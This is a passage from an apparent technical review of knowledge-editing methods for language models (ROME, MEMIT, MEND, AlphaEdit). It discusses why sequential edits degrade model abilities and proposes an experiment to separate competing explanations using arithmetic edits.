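Ren and colleagues explain the damage in terms of directions in which a layer's output normally varies very little. Suppose the output usually varies by 10 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, and an edit adds 0.005 to both. The change is 0.05% of the usual variation in the first direction but 50% in the second. If ten edits all push the same way, the change in the second direction reaches five times its usual variation. In general, after $T$ such edits the distortion is

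$R^{(T)} \approx T\,R^{(1)}$

where $R$ is the size of the change divided by the usual variation. This is a simplified case. Edits that push in different directions would partly cancel out, while the directions themselves also shift as edits accumulate, which could make the damage worse.

The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. With ROME and MEMIT, greater distortion was correlated with lower reliability (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96). However, distortion grows with the number of edits, so it would correlate with anything else that gets worse as edits accumulate. The number of directions distorted by a single edit also poorly predicts reliability after more edits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one ROME or AlphaEdit edit changed nearly every direction by more than its usual variation, whereas one MEND edit changed fewer than 1% of directions that much in the measured layers. Yet after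 10 edits, MEND's reliability on that model was zero and AlphaEdit's was 83%. Ren and colleagues themselves call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive account.

An earlier study, *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested a wider range of abilities in several models, including Llama 2 7B. Most methods preserved performance for up to about 20 edits. Beyond that, several made performance fall rapidly, and by roughly the same amount in world knowledge, arithmetic, commonsense reasoning and reading. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET (a related method), models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. ROME damaged larger models less, but size made little difference with MEMIT.

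An equal decline across abilities fits general damage better than damage to shared components, which should hurt some tasks more than others. It also casts doubt on the idea, which Merullo's results might suggest, that factual edits should harm arithmetic first because it depends on narrow directions. After 10 ROME edits, the DeepSeek model lost about 5% of its score in mathematics and about 10% on the general tests. But these mathematics problems test much more than calculation, so a set of plain arithmetic problems would be a better measure.

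The two studies disagree about MEND. Li and colleagues report in most places in their paper that it preserved abilities even after many edits, whereas Ren and colleagues found that it ruined their model within 10 edits. The studies used different models, and their settings may also have differed. Some of the damage attributed to an editing method may come from a particular implementation. For example, other researchers traced the sudden collapses with ROME to irregularities in its code.

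### Would better edits prevent these failures?

A defender of knowledge editing could reply that most of these experiments used crude edits. Researchers gave a method one statement, inserted it at a default layer and then criticized the edit for not spreading correctly. On this view, most failures would disappear if researchers located the procedure accurately and specified exactly what should change.

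The results on specification support this view. When researchers edited a formula, its description and a worked example together, models expressed the new rule far more consistently, though the tests may have overlapped with the edits. Fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences improved agreement in more complex sentences, where MEMIT made almost no difference. Better constraints on the weights also help, as AlphaEdit's mathematics scores show. Ren and colleagues accept that weight edits may still work under carefully controlled conditions or with better regularisation.

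The case for better localisation is weaker. If the best edits at random places can match an edit to the whole model, finding the right place may not be the main obstacle. He and colleagues also describe the possibility that, instead of each fact having its own neurons, each neuron contributes to many pieces of knowledge and each piece depends on many neurons. If so, even a perfect map would not show the editor a part that is safe to change. Better localisation might still help, since choosing layers from a circuit improved fine-tuning on some arithmetic tasks. Causal tracing of facts is also only one way to locate a behaviour, and nobody has repeated the GPT-J experiment on a calculation.

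Choosing a better location and specifying the edit better also cannot overcome the limits of the editing method. In the last layers, no rank-one edit can change both an answer of 95 to 96 and an answer of 45 to 46, however many examples the researcher provides. Using hundreds of examples and a more flexible update may work, but that amounts to a small training run.

### Separating the explanations

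Several of these explanations can be true together. An example can leave the scope of an edit open regardless of what happens inside the model. When many components share a procedure, overriding it is the easiest way for an editing method to produce one new answer, so this sharing may lead to overrides. An edit can also harm tasks that use the components it changes while degrading the weights more generally.

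For a particular edit, however, some of these explanations conflict. The edit either changed how the model adds or left addition intact and replaced the result. The damage either depends on what the researcher edited or would have been just as large after any other edit. No published experiment settles these questions for arithmetic, because researchers have studied damage by editing facts and have studied arithmetic circuits without using weight editors.

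One experiment could address all of them. The researcher would take a model that adds two-digit numbers reliably and edit three copies with the same method. The first would learn a single sum that is one too high, the second 500 such sums, and the third 500 false facts. A fourth copy would receive random weight changes in the same layers. The total size of the weight change would be equal in the last three copies. The researcher would also vary how many of the known arithmetic components the 500-sum edit could change.

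| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| New sums come out one too high after 500 examples, but not after one | one example left the scope open |
| With the same 500 examples, more new sums change as the edit covers more components | many components carry out addition |
| New sums change, but two-step problems still use the ordinary total | the edit overrides the answer |
| Edited sums harm subtraction more than edited facts do | addition and subtraction share components |
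| Edited sums, edited facts and random changes all do similar harm | the method degrades the weights |

The researcher should test the copies after 1, 10 and 100 edits as well as after all 500. With ROME, a model might stop producing sensible answers long before the last edit, and a collapsed model would fail every test in the table whatever the cause. AlphaEdit would be safer, but the researcher should first check that it can change sums at all, because it protects only the directions that factual text uses.
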